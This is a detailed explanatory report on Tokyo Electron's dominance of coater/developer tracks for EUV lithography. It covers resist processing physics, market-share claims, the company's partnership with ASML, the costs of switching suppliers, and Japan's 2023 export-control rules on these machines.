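# Tokyo Electron's near-monopoly on coater/developers for EUV lithography

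## What does a coater/developer do in EUV lithography?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). A scanner projects the pattern onto the wafer, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV scanners. A coater/developer, which engineers usually call a track, coats the wafer before exposure with resist, a light-sensitive film that records the pattern. After exposure, the track bakes and develops the film. Almost every EUV scanner in production has a track from the Japanese company Tokyo Electron (TEL) beside it. The two machines pass wafers directly to each other and together form a litho cluster.

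The most advanced AI processors and memory chips depend on EUV because their wiring is too fine for the older method, ArF immersion, to print in one exposure. ArF immersion shines 193 nm light through a layer of water. *Intro to Photolithography*, a training course from the memory maker Micron, gives the smallest printable half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) as 38 nm for immersion and 13 nm for EUV. TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI processors, spaces its finest metal lines 30 nm apart in its N5 process and 28 nm apart in N4, according to SemiAnalysis' *Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR Battle It Out*, which means half-pitches of 15 and 14 nm. Immersion scanners can print lines this fine only if the chipmaker splits one layer over several exposures, and each extra exposure adds steps, cost and alignment error.

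### From the bare wafer to the scanner

Wafers 300 mm across arrive at the track in sealed boxes of up to 25. The first module bakes each wafer to drive water off its surface, then applies hexamethyldisilazane vapour, which makes the surface water-repellent so that resist will stick to it. The track has to control the time and temperature of this treatment. If resist adheres poorly, narrow lines can topple during development.

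Many processes add an underlayer, a film that the track spins on and bakes before it applies the resist. In longer-wavelength lithography, the underlayer flattens the surface and suppresses reflections that would give the resist wavy sidewalls. EUV engineers also use it to adjust the contact between resist and wafer. For example, *Development of EUVL Material and Process for 16 nm Half Pitch*, by Maruyama, Hishiro and Kimura, describes underlayers that repel water to different degrees.

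Next, a nozzle dispenses a few millilitres of liquid resist onto the wafer, which spins at thousands of revolutions per minute until only a thin, even film remains. The spin speed sets the film's thickness. *Unraveling the Reaction Mechanisms in a Chemically Amplified EUV Photoresist* (Galleni, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used a film about 30 nm thick, uniform to half a nanometre. Thirty nanometres is one ten-millionth of a production wafer's diameter. A particle in the liquid or on the wafer leaves a streak, called a comet, as the resist flows outward. At the rim, the drying resist piles up into a bead three to five times as thick as the rest of the film. The track usually trims this bead with solvent. If the bead stays on, it can bubble in the next bake, according to the University of Minnesota's *Lithography Process Overview*. Problems with the liquid itself can be expensive. SemiAnalysis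 puts the cost of a single photoresist problem at a TSMC factory in 2019 at $550 million.

A soft bake at roughly 100 to 200 °C drives out the remaining solvent and hardens the film. Too little heat leaves solvent behind, and the film then gives off gas during exposure. This is a particular problem in an EUV scanner because the light travels through a vacuum between mirrors that must stay clean.

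Before the handover the wafer also has to cool to a fixed temperature. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree, so an error of a tenth of a degree changes the diameter of a 300 mm wafer by nearly 80 nm, several times the width of an EUV line. The scanner can correct for uniform expansion when it aligns the wafer, but uneven expansion is harder to correct and may leave the new layer misaligned with the one beneath it. The back of the wafer has to be clean too, because according to Micron a particle of 0.1 micrometres there can lift the surface enough to blur the image above it.

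### Twenty photons per square nanometre

Inside the scanner, light reflected from a patterned mask exposes the resist one small field at a time. The track is not involved in this step, but the physics of the exposure determines how much error is acceptable in the track's later steps.

The dose is the light energy that reaches each unit of area. Dividing it by the energy of one photon, hc/λ (Planck's constant times the speed of light, over the wavelength), gives the number of photons per unit area. A photon at 13.5 nm has an energy of about 92 electronvolts, or 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre (3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per square nanometre) delivers about 20 photons to each square nanometre. At 193 nm the photon energy is 1.03 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the same dose delivers about 290. *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) gives the same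 ratio for ionisation events, with one-fourteenth as many at the EUV wavelength for the same absorbed energy.

Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages N typically varies by √N. On a patch of resist 5 nm square, the EUV dose averages about 510 photons and varies by 4.4 per cent, compared with about 7,300 photons and 1.2 per cent for the 193 nm dose. Only absorbed photons cause chemical changes. If the film absorbs one photon in five (an illustrative share), the EUV count falls to about 100 and the variation rises to 10 per cent. *Patterning Sn-based EUV resists with low-energy electrons* (2019) notes that ordinary polymer resists absorb EUV light rather weakly. This is one reason for the interest in metal-oxide resists, which contain metal compounds, usually of tin, and absorb more.

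A higher dose would reduce the noise, but it takes longer to deliver, and scanner time is expensive.

EUV light also acts on the resist less directly than deep ultraviolet light does. At 193 nm, a photon starts the chemistry by exciting a molecule. In EUV, according to Galleni and colleagues, the photon knocks out an electron with 55 to 85 electronvolts of energy, which frees further electrons of lower energy, and these set off the reactions that record the image. Because the electrons travel before they react, they blur the image. *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026) identifies this blur, along with rough line edges, as a basic limit on making transistors smaller. The coater/developer causes none of this randomness, but the randomness uses up much of the permitted variation in line width, and any variation from coating, baking and developing has to fit into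 what remains.

### Acid, heat and line width

Galleni and colleagues describe chemically amplified resist as the main type now used in EUV lithography. The resist they tested, from the Japanese supplier Fujifilm, was about 76 per cent polymer, 17 per cent acid generator and 7 per cent quencher by weight. Side groups on the polymer keep it from dissolving in the developer. Exposure splits the acid generator, releasing acid, and the quencher, a base, neutralises stray acid.

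At this point the pattern exists only as a distribution of acid, and the polymer is still largely intact. The track moves the wafer from a chill plate to a hot plate for the post-exposure bake, typically at 90 to 140 °C for one to two minutes, according to Semiconductor Digest (2003). In the heat, an acid molecule cuts a protecting side group off the polymer, survives the reaction, and goes on to cut off more. Through this amplification, one acid molecule makes many sites soluble, so the scanner needs a much smaller dose, as University of Texas at Austin's *Photolithography Process Flow* explains. An absorbed photon can also produce more than one acid molecule, and *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) assumes four.

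The price is that the acid moves. During a bake of duration t it spreads over a distance of about

L ≈ √(2Dt),

where D is the diffusion coefficient, a measure of how readily the acid travels through the film. Hinsberg, Hoffnagle and Houle (2000), in *Chemistry and physics of the PEB process in a CA resist*, studied a resist for 248 nm light at IBM and found a diffusion length of about 5 nm after two minutes at 100 °C. That corresponds to a D of about 0.1 square nanometres per second. D climbs steeply with temperature. With the activation energy they measured in unreacted polymer, 36.5 kilocalories per mole, one extra degree near 100 °C raises D by about 14 per cent. The diffusion length then grows by about 7 per cent, or a third of a nanometre.

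Some resists blur far more than that. *Determination of resist parameters using the extended Nijboer-Zernike theory* fitted the same square-root law to resists for 193 nm light. Blur grew with bake time and temperature, and even in a resist with low bake sensitivity it was 31 nm, which would wipe out a pattern of 14 nm lines. EUV chemists have therefore looked for acids that diffuse more slowly, and Maruyama and colleagues designed an acid generator for this purpose.

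Diffusion is only part of why lines change width during the bake. Acid is sparse at the edge of an exposed area, so the reaction runs slowly there. A longer or hotter bake lets the reaction finish farther out, even if no acid moves. In simulations by Hinsberg and colleagues, this effect accounted for nearly all the change in 85 nm features. Diffusion began to matter below about 70 nm and dominated at still smaller sizes. EUV lines are much narrower than that, although their resists have different chemistry. The distinction hardly matters to a hot plate designer, because heat speeds up both processes.

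The temperature and timing of the post-exposure bake affect the width of printed lines. Cain, Naulleau and Spanos measured these effects in early EUV resists in *Critical dimension sensitivity to post-exposure bake temperature variation in EUV photoresists*. In one resist, each additional degree narrowed 100 nm lines by 1.46 nm and 60 nm lines by 1.82 nm. A second, less light-sensitive resist showed no clear trend with temperature, perhaps because random variation in the dose hid it, but it did respond to timing. Ten extra seconds on a 90-second bake narrowed nominal 50 nm lines from 52.6 to 48.4 nm, and lengthening the warm-up from 3 to 30 seconds widened them by about 8 nm. Older resists could be far more sensitive to temperature. In *Direct temperature metrology helps minimize CA-resist CD variation*, Parker, Dean and Miller (2000) report 3.84 nm per degree for a 193 nm resist and 16 nm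 per degree for APEX-E, a widely used 248 nm resist.

Suppose the width of a 14 nm line may vary by a tenth, or 1.4 nm, and the bake may account for a quarter of that variation. At a sensitivity of 1.5 nm per degree, temperatures must then match to within about a quarter of a degree, both across each hot plate and between all the plates in the track. Current commercial resists may well have a different sensitivity, so this is only a rough estimate.

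Such agreement is hard to achieve, partly because the wafer sits on a film of air about a tenth of a millimetre above the plate, so its temperature depends on gas flow and heat loss as well as on the plate's setting. Parker and colleagues took about two weeks to match three plates by printing and measuring test wafers. Using a wafer fitted with many temperature sensors, they matched three more in about two days, though a spread of 0.51 °C remained. Tiffany and Cohen identify the first five to seven seconds of the bake as the most critical for line width, and describe plates with several heating zones, each with its own sensor. Line widths vary across a wafer if the plate heats it unevenly, and from wafer to wafer if the plates are badly matched, even when the same scanner exposed the wafers at the same dose.

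### Developing without knocking the lines over

After the bake, the wafer cools and moves to a developer module, where a nozzle covers it with a solution of tetramethylammonium hydroxide in water. In a positive resist, the kind described so far, the exposed areas dissolve and the rest stays. The track controls the solution's flow, the development time and the wafer's spin. If development stops too early, resist remains in gaps that should be open, and the next etching step cannot cut there. Dissolved material can settle back onto the wafer, so a rinse follows.

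Rinsing can make the resist lines collapse. As the liquid dries, surface tension pulls neighbouring lines together with a pressure of up to 2γ/d, where γ is the surface tension and d the width of the gap. For pure water in a 14 nm gap, this is about 10 megapascals, a hundred times atmospheric pressure. Micron's rule of thumb is that lines tend to topple if they are at least three times as tall as they are wide, so a 14 nm line should be less than about 42 nm high. EUV resists therefore have to be thin, but a thinner film absorbs fewer photons and leaves less material to withstand etching. Adding surfactants to the rinse weakens the pull between lines. SemiAnalysis reported that lines collapsed in TEL's existing rinse once the pitch fell below 28 nm, and that TEL had found a new rinse that would work down to about 24 nm.

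Some processes end with a hard bake, which toughens the remaining resist against etching. UTEP's *Positive Lithography*, a university recipe for small wafers, prescribes 2.5 minutes at 120 °C. Too little heat leaves the resist vulnerable, and too much can soften the lines until they lose their shape. Micron's sequence has no hard bake and goes straight from development to inspection. If a wafer fails inspection, the factory strips off the resist and starts again, which is rarely possible after etching.

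### The LITHIUS Pro Z and the pace of the scanner

TEL's track for this work is the CLEAN TRACK LITHIUS Pro Z, which handles 300 mm wafers for both immersion and EUV lithography. TEL announced it on 14 February 2012 for release that autumn (Freixes, 2012, *Tokyo Electron to launch Clean Track Lithius Pro Z*) and promised higher throughput and fewer defects than its predecessor, the Pro V. Less than three months before that announcement, ASML (2011) had announced an agreement with TEL to speed up joint development. The product text in Environmental Expert's *Clean Track Lithius Model Pro Z* also lists automated monitoring and describes the machine as suited to the 10 nm generation of chips and beyond.

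A track is a set of small process modules with robots moving wafers between them. A 2021 Pro Z-i, an immersion version on sale through the equipment reseller Moov, has separate coaters for the resist and for the layer beneath it. Energy XPRT's *Clean Track Lithius Model Pro AP* describes the Pro Z as having compact spin modules and a transfer system that can align wafers. CAE's *Used TEL / TOKYO ELECTRON Clean Track Lithius #293595689 for sale* gives a fuller count for a 2004 predecessor: three resist coaters, two underlayer coaters, five developers and ten high-precision hot plates, plus chill plates and simpler hot plates.

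There are so many modules because each wafer spends far longer in the track than under the scanner's light. Assume, for illustration, a scanner that exposes 200 wafers an hour and a post-exposure bake of 90 seconds. The number of hot plates in use at any moment is then

200 × 90 / 3600 = 5.

That covers only one bake, with no time for loading or unloading. If each wafer occupies its plate for 120 seconds including loading and unloading, the track needs seven plates. The soft bake and the underlayer bake need their own plates, and the same arithmetic applies to coaters and developers. Moov's *LITHIUS* lists the first LITHIUS, the 2004 machine, at 150 wafers an hour. At that rate, ten high-precision plates allow 240 seconds of plate time per wafer.

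If one of five busy plates fails, the cluster can continue at 160 wafers an hour. If the whole track stops, for instance because of a fault in a shared robot, the scanner soon runs out of coated wafers and has nowhere to send exposed ones. Storing exposed wafers until the track restarts would be risky, because the wait between exposure and bake alters line widths, and traces of ammonia in the air can neutralise the acid. (The 2004 machine has ports for an ammonia monitor.) This is why chipmakers join the track to the scanner, although a track can stand alone for some coating or developing jobs.

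A track may hold more than 100 wafers, half an hour's output at 200 wafers an hour, so a breakdown can also spoil the wafers inside. SemiAnalysis put the price of an EUV scanner at about $150 million. Spread over five years of continuous running, that is about $3,400 for each hour the scanner is idle, not counting lost chip production.

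## How large is Tokyo Electron's share, and why has it lasted?

TEL has about 90% of the world market for coater/developers and says it has 100% of the market for those used in EUV production. Press reports often conflate the two figures, which describe different markets and are based on different evidence.

### Nine-tenths of all tracks

TEL's share of the broader market, which includes tracks for every kind of lithography, was 92 per cent in 2024, according to *全球半导体设备产业迎来密集突破期* (2026), a special report in the trade newspaper China Electronics News (中国电子报). Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026) puts the share at 91 per cent for 2025. The research firm wrote its report at TEL's request after attending the company's results briefing on 30 April 2026. Neither publication specifies who measured the share or whether it is based on revenue or machines.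 Both figures probably come from TEL, since Envalith relied on company information and the newspaper article is a profile of the company. The one-point drop could be a real loss, a rounding difference or a change of method.

TEL's share of revenue could be quite different from its share of machines. If its tracks cost twice as much as its rivals', for example, 92 per cent of revenue would correspond to only 85 per cent of machines.

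Tokyo Electron's annual integrated report, *統合報告書 2024* (2024), ranks the company first in coating and developing, based on its own estimate for 2023. Outside data support the ranking. *半導体製造装置メーカーに求められる事業戦略と経営戦略* (元山, 2024), a study from Japan's Mizuho Bank, uses figures from the market research firm Gartner for revenue from 2022 shipments. Gartner put world sales of coater/developers, also called tracks, at $3.67 billion, out of $100.6 billion for all wafer-processing equipment. The bank's chart shows Tokyo Electron first among track makers, followed by SEMES of South Korea and Kingsemi of China.

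Kumamoto Prefecture's *国家戦略特区支援利子補給金の活用* (2026), a presentation to a government council that September, gives a more recent but rougher figure of 90 per cent for the combined market share of all Japanese companies. TEL's share cannot be larger than that combined share, so the prefecture must have rounded the number or taken it from another year or another count.

The other established Japanese track maker is SCREEN, which is better known for wafer-cleaning machines and led that market in the Gartner data. A product list from SCREEN Semiconductor Solutions (2025) includes two coat/develop tracks, the DT-3000 and the SK-60EX/80EX. If TEL's claim about EUV is correct, chipmakers use SCREEN's tracks only with older kinds of lithography or for EUV research. SCREEN is not among the track makers on the Mizuho chart, so its track sales in 2022 were presumably smaller than Kingsemi's.

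### The history of the 100 per cent claim

TEL's claim about EUV originally excluded research laboratories and pilot lines. In 2020 Roger Chang, executive vice president of TEL's Taiwanese subsidiary, claimed 100 per cent of the market for EUV coater/developers "in high volume manufacturing". He made the claim in a promotional article on the website of DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper.

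Later versions dropped the limit. In the 2024 integrated report, TEL's chief executive, Toshiki Kawai, lists a 100 per cent share of coater/developers for EUV among the company's strengths. The report marks TEL's market rankings as company estimates for 2023, but gives no year, source or unit for the 100 per cent figure. The Japanese industrial newspaper Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun repeated the figure in October 2025, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Builds Major Kumamoto R&D Hub Near TSMC* (2025). In March 2026, 中国电子报 repeated it as a figure for 2024.

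These four statements probably all repeat one company's claim, and none cites an independent count. The claim is still plausible, because only a handful of chipmakers run EUV in volume, and a rival that had sold one of them an EUV track would have good reason to advertise the sale. A 100 per cent share is also the same whether TEL counted revenue or machines. It is safest to rely on Chang's version, which is that TEL supplies the tracks for high-volume EUV production, while laboratories may have others.

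Shipment totals are similarly easy to misread. TEL has shipped more than 3,000 machines of the LITHIUS Pro Z platform, according to 中国电子报, or roughly 220 a year since the planned launch in autumn 2012. Many of them work with immersion scanners, so the total is a poor guide to the number of EUV tracks. The far larger totals TEL gives investors cover every type of machine it makes. TEL's *有価証券報告書* (2025), its annual securities filing, puts that figure above 96,000, and Envalith put it above 100,000 in 2026.

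### Two decades beside ASML's scanners

TEL and ASML were already working together when they announced a formal alliance on 25 November 2003. According to ASML (2003), chipmakers ran scanners and tracks as loosely coupled machines and tuned many of their processes separately. The two companies aimed to couple the machines more tightly and raise a litho cluster's output to 150 wafers an hour. They agreed to exchange machines in early 2004 and to set up joint clusters in Europe, Japan and the United States, where customers could watch demonstrations and qualify processes. The programme covered immersion lithography, which became the industry's main method, and 157 nm lithography, which the industry abandoned.

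By the time of TEL and ASML's second agreement, on 30 November 2011, a customer's factory had processed 4,000 wafers in a day on an immersion cluster, an average of 167 an hour, which exceeded the 2003 target. Under the new agreement, TEL would install its newest EUV track at ASML's research base in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, where the two companies would use it and ASML's NXE:3300 scanner to develop processes. ASML listed their aims as smoother line edges, fewer collapsed lines, fewer defects and more uniform line widths. The last three depend heavily on the track. In return, ASML would put an immersion scanner in TEL's plant at Koshi, in Kumamoto Prefecture.

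TEL also placed its machines at imec, a Belgian research institute where chipmakers and their suppliers test new processes. Researchers there used TEL tracks with ASML's EUV prototype, the Alpha Demo Tool, then with the pre-production NXE:3100, and later with the production NXE:3400B. Chipmakers that took part in this research could therefore get to know EUV on a TEL track years before they had to buy one.

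In June 2021, TEL announced that it would also supply the track for ASML's first High-NA EUV scanner, the EXE:5000, which was destined for a laboratory ASML runs with imec in Veldhoven. Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and raising it from 0.33 to 0.55 reduces the finest printable half-pitch from 13 nm to about 8 nm. According to Asia Electronics Industry's *Tokyo Electron to Introduce Coater/Developer in imec-ASML EUV Lab*, TEL's machine was to handle chemically amplified resists, underlayers and liquid metal-oxide resists in a single unit. Metal-oxide resists need extra modules, because metal left on the back or the edge of a wafer can contaminate other equipment.

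These agreements are well documented, but their effect on sales is harder to establish. Neither the 2003 nor the 2011 announcement gives TEL exclusive rights, so ASML remained free to work with other track makers. TEL's existing lead may also be why ASML chose it as a partner, since ASML was already calling it the technology leader in coater/developers in 2003.

元山 argues that early joint development wins orders. If chipmakers call an equipment maker first, it learns what they need before its rivals do and can have a machine ready when production starts. TEL began selling directly to foreign chipmakers in the 1990s, and by the year to March 2023 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together made up more than 40 per cent of its sales. On Tokyo Electron's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, Kawai described working with customers on four generations of technology at once, looking ten years ahead.

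Goodwill probably does not fully explain why TEL's share has lasted. A court found TEL's Taiwanese subsidiary guilty over the unauthorised acquisition of TSMC trade secrets and fined it 150 million Taiwan dollars, although TEL denied that the organisation was involved. Envalith noted that at the April 2026 briefing where the verdict came up, TEL forecast that its track sales would grow by more than 50 per cent in the year to March 2027. The forecast shows no sign of customers leaving, but it covers all customers, so it does not prove that TSMC kept buying.

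### What a chipmaker would have to requalify

Before a litho cluster goes into production, the chipmaker has to qualify it. Engineers print test wafers, measure the lines, count the defects and adjust the settings until the results stay within limits. They approve the scanner with a given dose and focus, the resist, and the track recipe (spin speeds, bake times and temperatures, and the development step) as a combination. The mask is part of that combination too, because engineers slightly distort its shapes so that the printed pattern comes out right, and they calculate the distortion from measurements of the same process.

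A different track can upset this balance even if it runs nominally the same recipe. The warm-up effect that Cain and colleagues measured implies that a hot plate that takes one second longer to warm up widens a line by about 0.3 nm, if the effect is linear and current resists behave similarly. That is about a fifth of the 1.4 nm tolerance assumed earlier for a 14 nm line. Engineers could compensate by changing the bake or the dose, but they would then have to repeat the checks for each layer that the cluster prints and keep separate recipes for clusters that had been interchangeable.

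The work takes up scanner time. At the $3,400 per idle hour estimated earlier, a month of testing on one EUV scanner would cost about $2.5 million, not counting any lost chip production.

A cheaper track would do little to offset such costs. According to Gartner, chipmakers spent about 22 cents on tracks in 2022 for each dollar they spent on exposure machines. At that ratio, a rival track priced 20 per cent below TEL's would cut the cost of the cluster by less than 4 per cent. The chipmaker would lose that whole saving if the new track slowed the cluster by as much as it cut the cluster's cost. An EUV scanner costs far more than the average exposure machine, so an even smaller slowdown would probably wipe out the saving in an EUV cluster.

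Much of this reasoning is inferred from how the process works. The 2003 agreement confirms that TEL and ASML set up joint clusters partly for qualification, but it doesn't give the cost of changing suppliers. Envalith describes "lock-in" at TEL, meaning that a chipmaker has made a machine part of its process of record, the approved way of manufacturing a chip. But it applies the term to steps in making memory chips, not to tracks.

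Switching suppliers should be easiest when a chipmaker changes to a new scanner, a new resist or a new generation of chips, because it has to qualify the whole combination again anyway. Rivals have their best chance then, but TEL has prepared for these changes by installing its tracks early at Veldhoven and imec.

### Service and the Kumamoto site

TEL earns a lot from machines it has already sold. Its Field Solutions business, which covers parts, service, used equipment and modifications, brought in ¥626 billion in the year to March 2026, about a quarter of total sales. A remote service called TELeMetrics lets TEL's engineers read a machine's sensors, compare the machine with others and look for signs of a coming failure. In December 2025 TEL announced Epsira, a broader system for linking its equipment to customers' operations (Field Technologies Online, *Tokyo Electron Announces Epsira,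 A New DX Solutions Concept*, 2025).

Servicing thousands of similar machines plausibly helps TEL keep its track customers, because its engineers may already have seen a fault that is new to one factory. A supplier with few machines in the field has less of this experience. But TEL's service revenue covers all its products, so it doesn't measure how much this advantage matters for tracks.

The market's small size may also discourage newcomers. A company with a tenth of all track sales in 2022 would have earned about $370 million in revenue. TEL spent ¥191 billion (roughly $1.4 billion at the time) on research and development across all its products in the year to March 2023. It plans to spend more than ¥1.5 trillion on research and development over the five years to March 2029. TEL also makes machines for deposition, etching and cleaning, so it can adjust the resist process together with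 the steps around it.

Some of this money has gone into a ¥47 billion development building at the Koshi site for coater/developers, cleaning systems and wafer bonders, which TEL completed on 15 October 2025, according to Asia Electronics Industry's *Tokyo Electron Completes New IC Tool Development Line* (2025). The four-storey building has 27,000 square metres of floor space, is near TSMC's Kumamoto factory, and was due to start operating in spring 2026. Taiwan News reported that it would quadruple TEL's development capacity in the area. TrendForce, citing Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun, said High-NA EUV was a particular focus. The building is too new to explain how TEL won its share, but it may help TEL keep it.

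Kumamoto Prefecture presented plans for a new coater/developer factory that would raise the number of machines built to about 2.1 times the 2025 level by fiscal 2028. The factory would also build a new model for 2 nm-generation chips, designed to cut coating defects by at least half and raise productivity by at least a quarter. The prefecture did not name the company, but it is probably TEL, because its subsidiary Tokyo Electron Kyushu develops and makes TEL's coater/developers in Koshi, a city in the prefecture.

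## What do Japan's 2023 export controls say about EUV coater/developers?

Since 23 July 2023, exporters have needed a licence from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to send an EUV coater/developer from Japan to any country. This applies to TEL's exports because it makes its coater/developers in Kumamoto. The procedure is simpler for Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, home to the leading EUV chipmakers, than for China. The rule covers any machine designed for EUV resist, regardless of performance. It is less clear how METI treats a coater/developer that also serves immersion lithography.

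### How the controls came about

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It then asked Japan and the Netherlands for similar restrictions, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023). METI published a draft of Japan's rules on 31 March 2023, took public comments until 29 April and issued the final ordinance on 23 May, to take effect two months later. Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* dates the Dutch controls to 30 June.

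Yasutoshi Nishimura, then METI minister, told reporters that Japan was not following the United States or targeting any particular country. His remarks appear in CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary of the draft amendment by a Japanese centre that advises exporters on trade controls. Nishimura said the aim was to keep advanced chips out of military use. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) nevertheless described the measure as drawn up with exports to China in mind and in line with the United States.

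The ordinance added 23 items to the 10 categories of chipmaking equipment that already needed a licence. METI's summary (2023) lists eleven items for depositing thin films, three for cleaning, three for etching, one for annealing, one for inspecting masks and four for lithography. The lithography items are immersion scanners, EUV coater/developers, EUV pellicles (thin membranes that keep dust off the mask) and the machines that make them. As DIGITIMES pointed out, Japan makes no EUV scanners, so its EUV controls cover related equipment. In general comments to METI on 28 April 2023, CISTEC welcomed the ministry's apparent decision to limit the list largely to chokepoint-like items instead of including everything that might help to make advanced chips.

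### What the EUV item covers

Japan's 2023 export controls cover equipment designed to coat, deposit, heat or develop resist formulated for machines that make integrated circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. METI's amending ordinance (No. 25 of 2023) defines this equipment in a single clause, which is Article 6, item 17, sub-item wa (ワ) of the ministerial ordinance that specifies which goods need a licence.

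METI joined the four operations with "or", so a machine that performs only one of them needs an export licence. The control therefore covers a stand-alone oven for EUV resist as well as a complete track. Because the item includes the word "deposit", it would cover equipment for dry resist, which forms on the wafer from vapour, and not only equipment for liquid resist, which is spun on.

The clause sets no threshold for throughput, temperature control or defects, so any track designed for EUV resist needs an export licence, even if it performs worse than TEL's best machine. This would include any EUV track that a Japanese rival such as SCREEN might develop.

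*Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a set of translations from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that METI defined some of the 23 items by the technology they use and others by a performance threshold. The item covering EUV coater/developers is defined by technology, so it has no threshold for a manufacturer to design around. By contrast, one of the dry-etching items applied in 2023 only to machines that had, among other features, a gas valve that switches in under 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately heated or cooled zones. A manufacturer could avoid that item by fitting 19 zones. METI later widened it to 500 milliseconds and 10 zones, according to its May 2025 explanation of the amendments.

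The item for immersion scanners does have a threshold. It applies to scanners with a light source of 193 nm or longer if

0.25 × wavelength in nanometres / numerical aperture ≤ 45.

In theory, the left-hand side is the finest half-pitch the optics could print in one exposure. It comes to 35.7 for a 193 nm immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35, which therefore needs a licence, and 51.9 for a 193 nm scanner without water and with an aperture of 0.93, which falls outside the item. The dividing line at 193 nm is an aperture of 1.07. A lens working in air cannot exceed 1, so in practice the formula covers only immersion scanners at this wavelength.

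Japan already had an older scanner item, which still appears in CISTEC's April 2026 guide to the lithography controls. It covers every scanner with a wavelength below 193 nm, including every EUV scanner. For other scanners, it uses the same formula with 0.35 in place of 0.25. An immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 then comes out at 50.0 and is not covered, which explains why METI needed a new item in 2023. METI revised the new item's thresholds effective 8 September 2024, so the 2023 formula may no longer be the whole test.

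### Parts, software and know-how

Item 17 also covers components and accessories of the listed machines, so a replacement hot plate for an EUV track may need its own licence. In its comments on the individual items, CISTEC asked whether the control applied only to parts designed exclusively for a listed machine, or also to parts that fit unlisted machines. The answer matters for TEL because its EUV and immersion tracks belong to one product family and presumably share many components.

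Exporters also worried about spare parts for machines they had already delivered without needing a licence. CISTEC warned that if METI refused all licences for parts and technical support, Japanese companies could no longer maintain equipment they had sold and might have to cancel orders. It asked METI to consider each contract separately and to coordinate with the Dutch government, which faced the same problem.

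The controls also cover software designed for using an EUV track, as well as the technology needed to design or manufacture one, since existing rules control such technology for every item on the list. TEL would therefore need a licence to give a foreign company the drawings for its hot plates, even if no machine left Japan.

Hogan Lovells notes that Japan does not restrict Japanese citizens who live abroad from working in another country's chip industry. A Japanese engineer living in China could work on a Chinese coater/developer without METI's permission, provided the engineer brought no controlled technology from Japan.

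### Tracks that serve both EUV and immersion

The ordinance names no company or product. TEL's LITHIUS Pro Z platform serves both ArF immersion and EUV lithography, so its classification depends on what "designed" means in the ordinance. CISTEC told METI that it understood the item to mean machines dedicated to EUV resist, and asked whether machines also used for ArF were excluded. No reply from METI has been found, and it remains unclear whether the item covers such machines.

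Under CISTEC's reading, the item would cover only machines that can process EUV resist and no other kind. That would be odd, because it would exclude a Pro Z built to handle both kinds, the machine that matters most. METI could instead require a licence for every Pro Z because the platform can handle EUV resist. But many of these machines work with immersion scanners, so this broader reading would affect a great deal of trade in equipment for less advanced chips.

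The wording of the ordinance suggests that a track designed for EUV resist needs a licence even if it can also run ArF resist. METI wrote "specially designed" for EUV pellicles and masks but only "designed" for EUV tracks, which more easily fits a machine built for two purposes. CISTEC also asked METI to add "specially" to the item on inspecting EUV masks, but the final ordinance did not include it.

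Sub-item wa probably does not cover a track designed only for ArF resist. METI's notice of 3 April 2025 defines "track" for a different item using the same four operations, but it refers to resist formulated for lithography in general. METI therefore evidently regards tracks as a wider class than the machines in sub-item wa. It could judge each Pro Z by how TEL configured it, and the existence of an immersion version, the Pro Z-i, would make that practical. However, METI did not define the limit in the guidance it issued with the 2023 ordinance. The guidance's table of definitions has entries for imprint lithography and dry etching, but none for the EUV track item that lies between them.

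TEL may still know whether its EUV coater/developers need a licence. Hogan Lovells says exporters commonly consult METI informally when they are unsure. An unlicensed export can bring up to ten years in prison and, for a company, a fine of up to ¥1 billion or five times the value of the goods, whichever is higher. The limit based on value is higher for any machine worth over ¥200 million. METI can also ban the company from exporting for up to three years.

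### Who can buy one, and under what licence

Exporters normally apply for an individual licence for each sale. They submit details of the buyer, the end user and the shipping route, along with documents such as the contract and drawings of the plant layout. A company with a reliable internal control system can instead obtain a bulk licence, which covers many exports at once. A general bulk licence covers less sensitive trade with the most trusted countries. A special general bulk licence covers more countries but requires a stricter compliance programme. A specific bulk licence covers repeated dealings with one established customer.

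METI sorts destinations into groups, again labelled with Japanese syllables. Nakagawa and colleagues set out the bulk licences available for each group, and METI's April 2025 notice confirms them for EUV tracks:

| Export | Most trusted countries, including the US (i-1) | Intermediate group (to-2) | China's group (to-3) | North Korea's group (chi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV track | General or special general | Special general | Specific | None |
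| Software for using it | General or special general | Special general | Specific | None |
| Technology for designing or making it | Specific | Specific | Specific | None |

The controls are stricter for the technology used to make a coater/developer than for the machine itself. TEL can ship the machine to the United States under a general bulk licence, but it needs a specific bulk licence or an individual licence to send the technology.

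The simpler procedures apply to 42 countries and territories. Hogan Lovells says these belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and of goods with military uses. CISTEC more exactly lists them as the arrangement's 42 members minus Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore. If Taiwan had not been added, TEL would have faced the slower procedure for sales to TSMC's factories there.

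According to Nakagawa and colleagues, an exporter selling to China cannot use a general or special general bulk licence, but it may apply for a specific bulk licence. If METI refuses, or if the exporter has no established relationship with the customer, it must apply for an individual licence for each sale. This explains why other accounts seem to conflict. Jiji Press reported that exports to China would need individual licences, and Nishimura said the same of about 160 countries, including China. Hogan Lovells wrote that exports to China "require" a specific bulk licence, which overstates the rule because that licence is only an option.

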